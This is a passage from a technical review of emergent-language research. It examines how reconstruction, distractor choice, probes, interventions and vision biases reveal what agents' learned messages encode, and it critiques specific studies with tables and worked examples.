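|---|---|---|---|
| Human caption | 0.438 | 0.726 | 0.730 |
| Learned language | 0.247 | 0.638 | 0.642 |
| Random symbols | 0.022 | 0.485 | 0.493 |
| Fixed symbols | 0.031 | 0.492 | 0.499 |

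The learned language scores well above random symbols on all three. Because the photographs were new to the generator, this result also rules out a purely arbitrary identification code. Such a code would give the generator no information about a new photograph, however reliably the original agents could use it. The symbols must have kept roughly the same visual associations from one photograph to the next.

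DINOv2 is a questionable judge here because the sender uses the same version of DINOv2 to process images. A sender would therefore get credit for conveying whatever DINOv2 emphasizes. This is less worrying because the learned language does better on the other two judges. It covers 63% of the distance from random symbols to captions on CLIP and SigLIP, compared with 54% on DINOv2.

A message could convey more than a caption does. Stable Diffusion already worked with English, which gave captions an advantage, but people leave most of a scene out of a caption. Omoto and Taniguchi treat captions as a reference point rather than a fair comparison.

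### How much the generator fills in

An image generator produces a plausible photograph from almost any input, and even random symbols rarely led to a degenerate picture. Unrelated pictures therefore score almost 0.5 on CLIP, and only differences from the random baseline are informative. If a message conveys "kitchen", the generator will add a window and a table, and some of these will resemble the original by chance.

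Omoto and Taniguchi measured this by generating eight pictures from each of 1,000 messages. Two pictures from the same message in the learned language were 0.259 apart on average, and pictures from different messages were 0.333 apart. The variation introduced by the generator was therefore more than three-quarters as large as the difference between messages. The two distances were 0.176 and 0.398 for captions. Pictures generated from random symbols differed more within one message (0.312) than between messages (0.224). The learned messages constrain the picture, but much less tightly than captions do. A detail in a single picture is therefore poor evidence that the message conveyed it.

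The generator, Stable Diffusion, also limits what the test can detect. Omoto and Taniguchi argue that it can in principle learn any association between symbols and visual patterns, including patterns with no English name, but they acknowledge that its biases affect which content it can recover. Although the scoring uses no human list of attributes, the generator learned from captioned pictures, so human descriptions still have some influence on the test. If a symbol tracked a regularity that Stable Diffusion had never learned to control, the score would not reflect it.

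### Visual content that captions and categories miss

A high reconstruction score could still come from content that a caption would mention, such as "a dog on a beach". To test whether messages carry more than that, Omoto and Taniguchi chose two other photographs for each photograph, with captions about equally similar to its own. According to CLIP, one of the two looked similar to the original and the other didn't. They then checked whether they could use the original's message to pick out the one that looked similar. One method generated a picture from the message and compared it with both candidates. The other translated the message into English, using a network trained on captions, and compared the translation with the candidates' captions. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

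| Largest allowed difference in caption similarity | Reconstruction | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 70.8% | 73.6% |
| 0.10 | 65.5% | 63.7% |
| 0.05 | 63.5% | 57.1% |
| 0.02 | 63.3% | 55.4% |

Translation did slightly better than reconstruction under the loosest condition, but under the strictest it kept less than a quarter of its margin over chance, while reconstruction kept almost two-thirds. Translation's score was bound to fall, because the test removes the differences between captions that translation depends on. The 63.3% is more important because the messages still contained some information about which candidate looked more like the original, even when captions barely distinguished the two. This is the most direct evidence for the bolder form of the view, although the margin is modest and DINOv2 again judged similarity.

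A similar test compared reconstruction with concept best matching and topographic similarity, but this time the two candidates' messages were the same number of edits from the original photograph's message. Reconstruction identified the similar photograph 78% to 80% of the time. Concept best matching fell from 69% when the messages were one edit apart to 55% at three edits. Topographic similarity scored exactly 50% because it depends on message distance, which the test held equal for both candidates.

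That comparison makes topographic similarity look worse than it is. Omoto and Taniguchi stress that 81.5% of photograph pairs whose messages are one edit apart look dissimilar, but by the same definition so do about 99% of all pairs. Pairs one edit apart are about 18 times as likely to look similar as pairs chosen at random, so message distance does reflect appearance when messages are close.

Concept best matching used a poor list, the 80 object categories that come with the photographs, and counted only the most frequent category in each photograph. Pairing symbols one-to-one with 80 concepts leaves at least 176 of the 256 symbols unmatched, including any that stand for colours, backgrounds or arrangements. The result is evidence against this particular list, and a longer one that included those properties might have done much better.

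### Content without a name

Reconstruction shows that content is recoverable, which is the weakest sense of "encode". It doesn't identify a symbol that stands for the content, show that the receiver used it, or reveal what the content is. Omoto and Taniguchi note that their score can't yet separate the identity of objects from their layout or texture. To learn what a language is about, a researcher still has to describe the pattern in human words.

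A pattern can be hard to name even after someone isolates it. Mahaut and colleagues found a feature in messages about black dogs on white backgrounds and killer whales in front of snow. It is stable enough to detect, but no ordinary word covers it. A long description involving dark foregrounds and pale backgrounds might. If so, human concepts can describe the pattern, but the list of attributes left it out.

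Researchers can also easily give a signal the wrong name. Javar and Wakabayashi, in *Concept Bottleneck Model with Emergent Communication Framework for Explainable AI*, trained a sender to describe photographs of four cat breeds with a row of yes-or-no signals, from which a receiver predicted the breed. They then looked for links between the signals and 26 human-defined attributes, such as "slender body". They kept the signals that had no link to any attribute as possible new concepts for experts to examine. In a single run, they named five signals and left the rest unnamed.

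One signal was named "no visible whiskers", but the cats that activated it tended to be Russian Blues and did not always lack visible whiskers. The statistical support for all five names is also thin. With at least 24 signals and 26 attributes, there were at least 624 possible pairs, and Javar and Wakabayashi chose the pair with the lowest *p*-value in each round. In 624 independent tests of unrelated signals, the lowest *p*-value would average about 0.0016. The five they reported ranged from 0.0015 to 0.008.

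Bailey and colleagues respond more conservatively to the weaknesses of existing measures. They recommend that researchers adopt topographic similarity and performance on new combinations as standard tests of compositional structure, and extend the first into a family of measures that allow for synonyms and free word order. A shared standard would make results easier to compare. But synonyms and word order affect only how messages express the listed attributes, so these extensions would not detect a property that the list leaves out.

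## What success against distractors shows

Supporters of the three views disagree about whether winning a discrimination game is evidence that agents share attributes such as colour and shape. When a receiver finds the target, this shows only that the message excluded the distractors in that round. How much this reveals depends on the distractors.

Dale and Reiter (1995), in *Computational Interpretations of the Gricean Maxims in the Generation of Referring Expressions*, call a phrase a distinguishing description if it fits the intended object and nothing else in the context. If a small black dog stands beside a large white dog and a cat, "the black dog" and "the small dog" both qualify. So in English too, someone who saw only that the listener chose correctly couldn't tell whether the speaker had mentioned colour or size.

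### Sixteen objects and four attributes

Suppose every object has a colour (red or blue), a shape (circle or square), a size (large or small) and a pattern (plain or striped), which makes 16 objects. The sender sees only the target. The receiver chooses between the target and one distractor, drawn at random from the other 15 objects. A message that conveys only colour rules out the 8 objects of the other colour and leaves 7 that fit it as well as the target does. The receiver always wins against the 8 and wins half the time against the 7:

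accuracy = (8 + 7/2) / 15 = 76.7%

A message that conveys two attributes leaves three objects the receiver could confuse with the target, and a message that conveys three leaves one.

| Attributes conveyed | One random distractor | All 15 other objects as distractors | One distractor that differs only in a conveyed attribute | One distractor that differs only in an unconveyed attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
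| 1 | 76.7% | 12.5% | 100% | 50% |
| 2 | 90% | 25% | 100% | 50% |
| 3 | 96.7% | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% | – |

Agents that never communicate pattern can win 96.7% of their games, because only one of the 15 other objects differs from the target in pattern alone. The score also doesn't show that the agents use colour, shape, size or pattern at all. Agents win 76.7% of games with any code that divides the 16 objects into two groups of eight. There are 6,435 such divisions, and only four correspond to one of these properties.

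The last two columns suggest a better test, in which distractors differ from the target in one attribute at a time and accuracy is reported separately for each attribute. A language that encodes every attribute except pattern would then score 100% for colour, shape and size, and 50% for pattern.

This test works only if the sender can't see the distractor. A sender that sees both objects can win with two symbols by comparing them, as in the photograph games, without naming any attribute.

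A receiver can also sometimes identify the target from the candidates alone. Suppose it sees the target together with all four objects that differ from it in one attribute. Any two of those distractors differ from each other in two attributes, so the target is the only candidate that differs from every other in just one. A receiver could learn to pick it without any message. In *Emergence of Linguistic Communication from Referential Games with Symbolic and Pixel Input*, Lazaridou, Hermann and colleagues (2018) chose distractors that tend to appear with the target in photographs, so that a goat was more likely to come with a sheep and a cow than with a bike or an eggplant. The agents similarly exploited this uneven sampling and won up to 40% of games soon after training began, using what the paper calls a degenerate strategy. Training a receiver with random messages shows how often it can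 win from the candidates alone.

A code can also pass the test without a symbol for any attribute. If the two values of each attribute are numbered 0 and 1, the sender's only symbol could convey whether the target's four numbers add up to an even or an odd total. Changing any single attribute switches the total between even and odd, so the receiver can always tell the target from a distractor that differs in one attribute. By itself, the symbol gives no information about colour, shape, size or pattern, much like the first symbol of the match code. Agents that train only against such distractors have a reason to adopt this code, since it needs only one bit. It fails against distractors that differ in two attributes, because the two totals are then both even or both odd and the receiver can only guess.

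### One language, easy and hard distractors

Omoto and Taniguchi measured how much the choice of distractors matters for photographs. They kept the messages and receiver from their image-reconstruction study and changed only the distractors, which were either random photographs or the ones most similar to the target as measured by CLIP, a network that neither agent used.

| Candidates | Random distractors | Most similar distractors | Guessing |
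|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 98.8% | 71.4% | 3.1% |
| 100 | 96.6% | 63.8% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 79.8% | 55.2% | 0.1% |
| 5,000 | 49.8% | 50.8% | 0.02% |

With 5,000 candidates, both methods select the whole test set, so the gap disappears. Most of the errors in the right-hand scores come from the 31 most similar photographs, which lower accuracy from 100% to 71.4%. Adding the other 4,968 lowers it by only another 20.6 points.

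A score of 71.4% against photographs similar to the target, where guessing would give 3.1%, requires messages with a good deal of visual detail. Omoto and Taniguchi therefore go too far when they conclude that accuracy reflects the distractors rather than the visual content of the messages. Scores also allow a fair comparison between two languages tested on the same candidates. But the score doesn't show which details the messages contain, because the similar photographs differ from the target in many ways at once.

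Samiei, Jamalkhah and Soleymani Baghshah (2026), in *Towards Test-Time Adaptation for Emergent Language under Complexity Shifts*, found that accuracy also fell on ImageNet photographs when the distractors came from the target's own class. They compare this to the word "dog", which distinguishes a dog from cars and aeroplanes but not from dogs of other breeds.

They also developed a partial remedy. Their sender first plays the game with itself, so it has a network for interpreting its own messages. At test time, the sender uses that network to check how well a message singles out the target from the candidates, and adjusts its message generator to improve the result. Accuracy improves even though the receiver stays fixed, so the adjusted messages must draw on distinctions the receiver could already interpret. When the receiver picks a lookalike instead of the target, the sender may have left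 out a difference that their language can express.

### Scenes in which only colour differs

Künkele and Dobnik (2025), in *Learning to Refer*, came close to the one-attribute test. They generated 3D scenes of simple objects that vary in shape, size and colour. In scenes with two or five objects, the target could share some attributes with the distractors but never all three. In a third set, the target appeared with six to nine distractors of the same shape and size, so only colour distinguished it.

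The sender received cropped pictures of all the objects, with the target first. The receiver saw the whole scene, divided into 196 regions, and assigned each a probability of containing the target. Its score was the total probability it gave to the nine regions around the target, so a receiver that spread the probability evenly would score 4.6%. Künkele and Dobnik report results for 20 combinations of message length and vocabulary size. They also trained the receiver with random messages and, in a separate experiment, with English descriptions such as "brown cylinder".

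| Scenes | Random messages | Best trained pair | Combinations clearly better than random messages | English descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two objects | 62% | 96% | 17 of 20 | 95% |
| Five objects | 50% | 84% | 5 of 20 | 92% |
| Only colour differs | 42% | 68% | 2 of 20 | 95% |

The random-message scores are surprisingly high, given that picking an object at random would score about 50% with two objects, 20% with five, and 10% to 14% in the colour scenes. In the larger scenes, the receiver may be looking for the odd one out, because only the target is guaranteed to differ from every other object. Measured from these baselines, the best pairs closed 90% of the gap to a perfect score with two objects, 68% with five, and 45% when only colour differed.

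In the colour scenes, 18 of the 20 combinations failed to do clearly better than random messages. These scenes would seem to be the easiest for agents that name attributes, since eight words would cover the eight colours and mentioning shape or size would not help. The result is some evidence against the view that human attributes appear when the task calls for them, because this task called only for colour.

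A receiver of the same design reached 95% in the colour scenes when it learned from English descriptions, so it could distinguish the colours and use words for them. Künkele and Dobnik also trained the sender separately to produce English descriptions, and it got 93% of them entirely right in these scenes. Each agent could therefore handle colour words when given a vocabulary, but most pairs failed to establish their own through the game. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, since the receiver that learned English had a hidden layer three times as large. The colour scenes also contain more objects than the others, so the lower scores there may partly reflect the number of distractors.

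The two successful pairs must have conveyed something that distinguishes objects of the same shape and size. That could be a name for the colour, such as "brown", but the sender saw every object and could also have sent a comparison, such as "the darkest one here". It might even have used some clue to the target's position that remained in the cropped pictures. Künkele and Dobnik leave analysis of the messages to future work.

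### Winning with unrelated inputs

Even a perfectly trained pair may group inputs in a way that makes no sense to a person. Ben Zion and colleagues studied this mathematically by asking what inputs with the same message have in common. They call a code semantically consistent if such inputs are, on average, more alike than inputs in general:

average over messages of Var(X | message) < Var(X)

Here X is the input, written as a list of numbers, and Var is the average squared distance from the mean. The average on the left weights each message by how often the sender uses it.

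In a reconstruction game, the receiver's best response to a message is the mean of all the inputs that share it. The remaining loss equals the left side of the inequality, so the sender does best by giving similar inputs the same message. Ben Zion and colleagues point out that k-means clustering, a standard method for sorting data into groups, minimizes the same quantity. If at least one code available to the sender is semantically consistent, then every optimal code is also semantically consistent.

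A discrimination game works differently. The best receiver divides its probability equally among the candidates that would have produced the message it received. The loss therefore depends on how often two candidates share a message, and not on whether those candidates are alike. With one distractor, the sender minimizes

sum over messages of P(message)²

which is lowest when the sender uses all messages equally often. Any code that does so is optimal, even if it assigns inputs to messages at random.

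Ben Zion and colleagues give an example with six messages and 12 equally likely inputs, the numbers from 1 to 6 and from −1 to −6. One optimal code gives each number the same message as its opposite, so 6 shares a message with −6. The table compares this code with one that groups neighbours, such as 5 and 6. The distractor is drawn independently, so it can be the same number as the target.

| Inputs that share a message | Accuracy with one distractor | Reconstruction loss |
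|---|---|---|
| Neighbours | 91.7% | 0.25 |
| Opposites | 91.7% | 15.17 |

The variance of all 12 numbers is also 15.17, so the code that groups opposites is not semantically consistent. In a reconstruction game, its receiver could do no better than answer 0 every time. The even-or-odd code for the 16 objects is not semantically consistent either. If the same object can be drawn twice, two objects with the same message differ in two attributes on average, as do two objects drawn from the whole set.

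Ben Zion and colleagues proved that when distractors come from other categories, the loss also rewards messages whose inputs all belong to one category. If every distractor belongs to the target's category, the incentive is reversed, because naming the category excludes none of them. The ideal code then spreads each category evenly over all the messages, so a message gives no information about the category. Such distractors are useful for testing whether a finished language conveys a fine distinction, but agents that train only on them have no incentive to convey the category.

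These proofs describe optimal codes for receivers that can compute any function, and they assume that numerically similar inputs have similar meanings. Real agents meet neither condition exactly, so Ben Zion and colleagues also trained agents on pictures of coloured shapes and handwritten digits, using four-symbol messages. For each language, they measured how much the pictures with the same message varied, and compared this with the variation after shuffling the pictures among the messages. All the agents then had to find the target among 41 candidates. For agents trained on reconstruction, the candidate closest to the picture the receiver produced counted as their choice.

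| Pictures | Training game | Target found | Reduction in variation compared with shuffling | Distinct messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | Reconstruction | 32% | 48% | 307 |
| Shapes | Discrimination | 62% | 18% | 252 |
| Digits | Reconstruction | 88% | 64% | 2,524 |
| Digits | Discrimination | 79% | 31% | 402 |
| Digits | Discrimination, distractors always other digits | 87% | 24% | 287 |

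For the shapes, the discrimination agents won almost twice as often as the reconstruction agents but had a less consistent language, which is good evidence that higher accuracy doesn't require greater consistency. Their language was still more consistent than a shuffled baseline, so their codes were not arbitrary. The discrimination agents also used fewer distinct messages than the reconstruction agents, although spreading inputs over more messages would have lowered their loss. Ben Zion and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't explain this.

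The measure of variation may favour reconstruction, because it used the internal representations of a network that also learned by reconstructing pictures. A consistent language also does not necessarily use one symbol per attribute. On the shapes, the reconstruction languages had higher topographic similarity than the discrimination languages (0.34 against 0.09). But the discrimination languages scored higher on positional disentanglement (0.19 against 0.04) and bag-of-symbols disentanglement (0.32 against 0.11), though these two scores varied widely between runs.

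Ben Zion and colleagues also defined a stricter property, spatial meaningfulness, which requires inputs with *similar* messages to be alike as well. They proved that reconstruction favours this property if small changes to a message can change the receiver's output only slightly. Their experiments did not confirm this advantage. When they grouped related messages, reconstruction gave a larger improvement over shuffling for shapes (4.4% against 2.9%) but a smaller one for digits (6.8% against 9.2%).

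Reconstruction also doesn't guarantee that messages convey fine distinctions. Denamganaï tested English descriptions of a language model's internal activations, written by a network trained on reconstruction. Automated readers had to choose the true account of a conversation using only the description. For Qwen2.5-7B, they closed 58% to 74% of the gap between chance and a perfect ranking when the alternatives came from other conversations. When the alternatives differed from the true account in only one or two claims, a language model acting as the reader closed 12% of the gap. It closed at least 92% when it read the conversation itself, so the descriptions had lost most of what distinguished the accounts.

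### How distractors affect translation into English

Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, examined whether harder distractors bring a language closer to English. They trained agents on photographs of everyday scenes, with nine distractors per game chosen in one of four ways. If the target was a giraffe, the distractors could be random pictures, pictures from other categories, pictures from the same broad group (such as cows), or other pictures of giraffes.

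Levy and colleagues then trained a program to translate the messages into English without showing it any message paired with its caption. The program started from a language model and learned from two separate collections, one of messages and one of captions. Training involved translating a text into the other language and back, then comparing the result with the original. The researchers scored the translations with BLEU, which measures how many short sequences of words a translation shares with a reference text. They compared each translation with five human captions and used the best match.

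| Distractors | Accuracy with ten candidates | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 80.2% | 6.85 |
| Other categories | 78.4% | 9.21 |
| Same broad group | 77.4% | 6.08 |
| Same category | 70.5% | 7.41 |

Translation quality does not rise or fall steadily with the similarity of the distractors. The clearest result is that translation scores highest when the distractors come from other categories. This broadly fits the analysis by Ben Zion and colleagues, because the target's category helps to exclude distractors in that game and captions usually mention the main object. The category isn't always enough, though, because a photograph chosen for its zebra may also contain a giraffe. The difference between random and same-category distractors is within the margin of error, and each of the four BLEU scores rests on only three trained languages.

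Agents that had to distinguish one giraffe from another used only 56% of their symbols, compared with 66% to 73% in the other games. Levy and colleagues had expected this game, the hardest, to produce the most detailed language. They suggest that the agents relied on low-level features such as camera angle, background and object size, which would require fewer symbols, but they did not test this directly. They attribute the fairly good translations from this game to its small, predictable set of messages.

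The translations are also weaker evidence about the messages than their fluency suggests. In one example, the program described a table with a laptop "and a mouse", although the photograph showed no mouse. A program that has learned to write typical captions can get some BLEU points even when it describes the wrong picture. Translations of untrained agents' messages scored only 0.07, but shuffling the trained agents' translations among the photographs would give a stricter baseline. When CLIP was used to compare each translation with the photograph itself, the four games scored 0.18 to 0.19, compared with 0.15 for untrained agents and 0.29 for human captions, so the messages did convey something about the pictures.

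Harder distractors had a more consistent benefit in *Computational Language Acquisition with Theory of Mind* (2023), where speakers learned to describe pictures in English words. Training on harder distractors raised a fluency score by 25% to 46% and lengthened descriptions by at least one word on average. When distractors were chosen partly or wholly for their similar captions, the overlap between the speakers' nouns and those in human captions rose from 0.41 to 0.49. The speakers' words already had meanings, so harder games could lead them to choose more precise words. Levy and colleagues' agents had to invent their symbols, and nothing in their game required them to make distinctions that English speakers make.

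## What removing or changing an attribute shows

When colour and shape are correlated, a probe can predict colour from messages that convey only shape, so the messages can wrongly appear to encode colour. More data with the same correlation won't correct this mistake. A researcher can correct it by recolouring a red circle blue and having the sender describe it again. If the message stays the same, the sender was not conveying that circle's colour.

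Researchers remove or change attributes in at least four ways, each of which supports a different conclusion. They can train new agents in a world where the attribute never varies, or test already trained agents there. They can also edit one input and observe the sender's message, or edit one symbol of the message and observe the receiver's choice.

### Four interventions on the match code

In the match code, the first symbol marks whether the colour and shape indices agree, and the second gives the shape.

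| Intervention | Result with the match code | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Train new agents on circles only | Any successful new code has a symbol for colour | What agents learn to convey in the new world |
| Test the trained agents on circles only | The first symbol becomes a perfect colour word | How the messages vary with colour among circles |
| Change the colour or shape of one input | Colour flips the first symbol, and shape flips both | Whether the sender's message depends on that attribute |
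| Change one symbol of a message | The first symbol flips the decoded colour, and the second flips both colour and shape | Whether the receiver's choice depends on that symbol |

Training new agents gives no information about the old code. If the new agents have four possible messages and only a red circle and a blue circle to describe, there are 4 × 3 = 12 one-to-one codes. In each code, the two messages differ in at least one position, and the symbol in that position separates red from blue. All 12 codes therefore contain a colour word, whether or not the old code did.

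Removing shape by testing the trained agents only on circles is more misleading, because they still use their original code, but it can now appear to encode the human-defined attribute of colour. Red circles get 00 and blue circles get 10, so a linear probe predicts colour perfectly, although it can reach at most 75% accuracy on all four objects. The meaning of the first symbol reverses for squares, where 1 goes with red and 0 with blue, so a dictionary based on circles would get the colour of every square wrong.

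Editing can also mislead a researcher who tests only one attribute. Suppose that changing an object's colour flips only the first symbol of a two-symbol message, and that changing the first symbol makes the receiver decode a different colour but the same shape. A code with one position per attribute would give the same results, so a researcher who ran only these two tests would conclude that the first symbol means colour. But in this code, changing the shape flips both symbols, and recolouring a red object blue changes the first symbol from 0 to 1 for a circle but from 1 to 0 for a square. The first symbol therefore depends on both colour and shape.

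*Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) edits part of an agent's state and records how often its usual message changes. This is a good test of whether the sender responds to that part of its state, but it cannot distinguish the plain code from the match code. In both, every change of colour or shape produces a new message, so both would score 100%.

### Training agents where an attribute no longer helps

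In *Internal and external pressures on language emergence* (2020), Rodríguez Luna, Hupkes and colleagues trained separate agents on four versions of a game in which a receiver chose among four pictures. Each picture showed one object, which had one of three shapes, one of three colours, one of two sizes and one of nine positions on a grid.

In the standard version, both agents saw the same picture of the target. In the "location invariance" version, the object was in a different place in the receiver's picture, so its position did not help identify it. In the "colour constancy" version, the two pictures differed in brightness, but objects still came in three colours. In the "world distribution" version, some shapes were more common than others, and each shape appeared in some colours more often than others. The table shows how accurately a probe recovered each attribute from the messages.

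| Version | Shape | Colour | Size | Row | Column |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 56% | 84% | 86% | 98% | 98% |
| Different position | 84% | 100% | 100% | 33% | 33% |
| Different brightness | 54% | 82% | 81% | 100% | 100% |
| Uneven frequencies | 80% | 91% | 94% | 99% | 98% |
| Guessing | 33% | 33% | 50% | 33% | 33% |

Once position was useless, it disappeared from the messages, and colour, size and shape became easier to recover. This supports the view that agents convey human attributes when the task calls for them, but it doesn't establish what the standard agents relied on. Naming only the position would win about 85% of standard games, and the standard agents won 99%, so they must have used something else as well. Finding out whether it was colour would require recolouring the objects they were shown.

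Changing the brightness alone made little difference to how well colour was recovered. When Rodríguez Luna and colleagues also penalized long messages and large vocabularies, changing the brightness raised recovery of colour from 45% to 67% but lowered recovery of shape from 53% to 36%. Each figure is an average over only three runs.

Rodríguez Luna and colleagues consider the uneven world the most successful, since its messages conveyed every property well. However, 33% is the wrong baseline for that world. Within their limits on the unevenness, a probe could get up to 47% of shapes right by always predicting the most common one, and up to 87% of colours right from the shape alone. The unevenness can't explain the whole improvement, because recovery of size also rose, though they did not make one size more common.

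Agents whose messages had more recoverable attributes were not better at identifying new objects. Rodríguez Luna and colleagues retrained each version without red triangles, blue squares and green circles, then tested the agents on those objects. The agents that could not use position were right 33% of the time, compared with 60% for the standard agents and 25% for guessing. The standard agents could still identify a red triangle by its place on the grid, which may explain their advantage.

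*The Emergence of the Shape Bias Results from Communicative Efficiency* (Portelance, Frank and colleagues, 2021) varied how often agents needed an attribute. The 320 objects combined ten shapes, eight colours, two materials and two sizes, and the receiver chose the target from four candidates. In some games, the candidates differed only in shape. In the rest, the researchers drew them at random.

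When all the games were random, the agents were better at distinguishing colours than shapes. The reward alone doesn't explain this preference, since naming only the shape would win about 86% of random games and naming only the colour about 83%. Portelance and colleagues suggest that colour is easier for the networks to detect because it is visible in any small patch of the object. As the researchers increased the share of shape-only games, the agents became better at shape and worse at colour. When 40% of the games were shape-only, the agents strongly preferred shape.

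Fourteen generations of agents were then trained, each learning partly from the one before. The preference for shape lasted while 40% of the games required agents to communicate shape. It disappeared when later generations played only random games, even though the first teachers had it. A language can therefore change what it conveys when the need for an attribute changes, so retrained agents are a poor guide to the original code.

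### Which of five features agents leave out

Bernard and Mickus (2023), in *So many design choices*, let agents ignore one attribute. Each picture showed a cube or sphere that was red or blue, large or small, on the left or right, and at the top or bottom. The agents trained on 16 of the 32 combinations. Any two of these differed in at least two attributes, so the receiver could still win every training game if the sender omitted any one attribute. The receiver's target was a different picture of the same combination, so details specific to the sender's picture were unreliable clues to the target.

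Choosing the combinations this way also creates a correlation among the features. If the values of each feature are numbered 0 and 1, the totals for the 16 training combinations are either all even or all odd. Any four features therefore determine the fifth, although three or fewer give no information about it. A flexible probe tested on these combinations could recover the shape perfectly from messages that conveyed only the other four features. Bernard and Mickus avoided this problem by evaluating the agents on all 32 combinations, where the other features do not determine the shape.

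Bernard and Mickus's probes were decision trees that counted how often each symbol occurred. In the runs they examined most closely, the probes recovered colour, size and both positions with at least 96% accuracy, but shape with only 53% to 56%, where guessing gives 50%. Bernard and Mickus conclude that the agents left shape out because it was the hardest feature to recognize. When training also rewarded the agents for keeping their choices varied, recovery of shape rose to between 60% and 66%.

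A probe that counts symbols would miss a shape conveyed by their order. To measure the effect of order, Bernard and Mickus shuffled the symbols in each message before giving it to the receiver. The receiver kept 89% to 92% of its confidence in the target; it would have kept about half if the shuffled message gave it no information. Most of the information the receiver used therefore did not depend on order, but the small loss means that order may have conveyed some information about shape.

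The agents' success is little help in determining whether they encode human-defined attributes or patterns of their own. Distractors rarely differ from the target in shape alone, so a pair that never conveyed shape could still average 98.4% across all combinations, close to the 98.5% averaged by the best group of agents.

Bernard, Mickus and Takamura (2024), in *The Emergence of High-Level Semantics in a Signaling Game*, used the same kind of pictures to study how much guidance agents need. They varied whether the receiver's target was the sender's own picture and whether the distractor always showed a different combination. They also measured what they call abstractness by having the receiver choose between the sender's picture and another picture of the same combination. A score of 1 means that the receiver can't distinguish the two pictures, and 0 means that it distinguishes them with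 certainty.

| Receiver's target | Distractor | Shape | Size | Colour | Horizontal position | Vertical position | Abstractness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New picture, same combination | Different combination | 64% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.99 |
| Sender's picture | Different combination | 82% | 99% | 99% | 100% | 100% | 0.85 |
| Sender's picture | Any picture | 62% | 87% | 68% | 81% | 75% | 0.51 |

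The result in the second row surprised Bernard and colleagues. These agents could have won by describing the background or the lighting, and early in training they did convey many details of the particular picture. But over 1,000 rounds of training they gradually shifted to the five listed features, and they conveyed shape better than the agents in the first row. This is evidence that agents don't always settle for the easiest detail. The distractors still gave them a hint, because each one differed from the target in at least one listed feature. In the third row, where agents didn't have that hint, recovery of colour fell to 68%.

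High abstractness shows that the receiver does not use details of the sender's picture. The messages may still contain those details, since a receiver can ignore information it gets.

Bernard and colleagues also tried replacing the hint with an adversary, a third network that used each message to generate a fake picture. The receiver had to reject the fake as well as the distractor, so messages about easily copied details such as the background became less useful. Messages became less specific to one picture, with abstractness rising from 0.51 to 0.59. Size and position became easier to recover, but recovery of colour fell from 68% to 60%.

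### Changing how the agents see

The difficulty of recognizing shape suggests that a language depends on the agents' vision as well as the game. Ohmer, Marino and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Mutual Influence Between Language and Perception in Multi-Agent Communication Games* by keeping the game fixed and changing the vision networks. They used 64 kinds of object, with four colours, four sizes and four shapes. The sender sent three symbols, and the receiver picked the target from three pictures.

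Before the game, each vision network learned to classify the objects. Normally the correct answer for a picture of a tiny red cylinder puts all the weight on "tiny red cylinder". To create a bias towards colour, Ohmer and colleagues spread part of the weight over the other red objects:

training label = 0.4 × correct class + 0.6 × equal shares for the other 15 classes of the same colour

Each of the other red classes thus received a weight of 0.04, and the network came to treat red objects as similar. Other networks learned a bias towards size or shape in the same way. Ohmer and colleagues then froze the vision networks, trained the agents to communicate, and measured how much of the uncertainty about each attribute the messages removed:

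effectiveness = 1 − H(attribute | message) / H(attribute)

Effectiveness averaged 0.87 for the attribute that the agents' vision emphasized and 0.47 for the others. All the agents played the same game with the same pictures, so the difference in vision must have caused the difference in messages. The agents could choose which attributes to name because naming any two of the three would win about 95% of games. A bias in the sender's vision affected the language more than a bias in the receiver's.

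The network without an added bias already represented colour far better than size or shape. Ohmer and colleagues attribute this to the input format, which gives networks direct access to red, green and blue values. An emergent language may therefore convey colour because of how computers store pictures rather than because the task requires it.

They also tested the reverse influence by teaching existing languages to new receivers whose vision could still change. A receiver that learned a language about shape began to represent differences in shape more accurately. Averaged across the languages, the correlation between the receivers' representations and the full list of attributes rose from 0.44 to 0.52. These receivers kept practising object classification while they learned the language. Without that practice, their vision still shifted towards the attribute the language conveyed, but the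 match with the full list did not improve.

### Changing messages and watching the receiver

So far, these experiments mostly show what senders put into messages. Lowe and colleagues designed a test of whether messages affect what receivers do, called the causal influence of communication. They replace the message in a given game with each possible alternative and measure how much the receiver's action probabilities change. Changing the message had almost no effect in 89% of their payoff games with two actions per player, and in 99.9% of those with eight.

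Lowe and colleagues replaced every delivered message with a random one throughout training, so that no message could be useful. The messages that agents chose to send still predicted their own actions, because each agent used the same internal layers to choose both. This link almost disappeared when each agent had a separate network for messages.

Receivers may also use messages only some of the time. *Interpretation of Emergent Communication in Heterogeneous Collaborative Embodied Agents* (Patel, Wani and colleagues, 2021) describes a navigator that searched realistic 3D buildings for coloured cylinders, helped by a second agent, the oracle, that had a map. In the task with three cylinders, the navigator found 26% of them alone and 63% to 70% with the oracle's help, depending on the form of the messages. In one version, a probe used the oracle's messages to pick the cylinder's direction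 from four ranges and was right 58% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing.

Patel and colleagues then sent the navigator random messages whenever the cylinder was in view, and its performance did not change. When they placed a false goal in the building without adding it to the oracle's map, the share of goals found dropped to 29%. They conclude that the navigator ignores the oracle once it can see a goal. Yet the oracle kept sending the same kinds of message, and in one version it used most of its symbols to distinguish places within the navigator's field of view. A probe would therefore find detailed location information in messages that the navigator was ignoring.

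They also report that the navigator moved forward 63% of the time after the symbol for a distant goal ahead, and 44% after the symbol for a goal behind it. They offer this as evidence that messages influence actions, but it is only a correlation. The navigator might have moved forward because it saw the goal. The test with random messages is more informative because it changes the message while keeping the navigator's view the same.

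Wolff, Mayer and colleagues (2024), in *Bidirectional Emergent Language in Situated Environments*, looked for the moments when messages matter. In one of their games, two players who couldn't see each other had to stop two balls from getting past them. At each moment, the researchers tried every alternative incoming message and recorded the largest change in the player's action probabilities. They then replaced messages with noise, either at the moments when this change was large or at the other moments. The table gives the average game length with one-symbol messages for this game and a second one, in which the players collected objects before they vanished.

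| Game | No noise | Noise at insensitive moments | Noise at sensitive moments | Noise throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two balls | 844 | 803 | 444 | 460 |
| Collecting objects | 231 | 256 | 47 | 47 |

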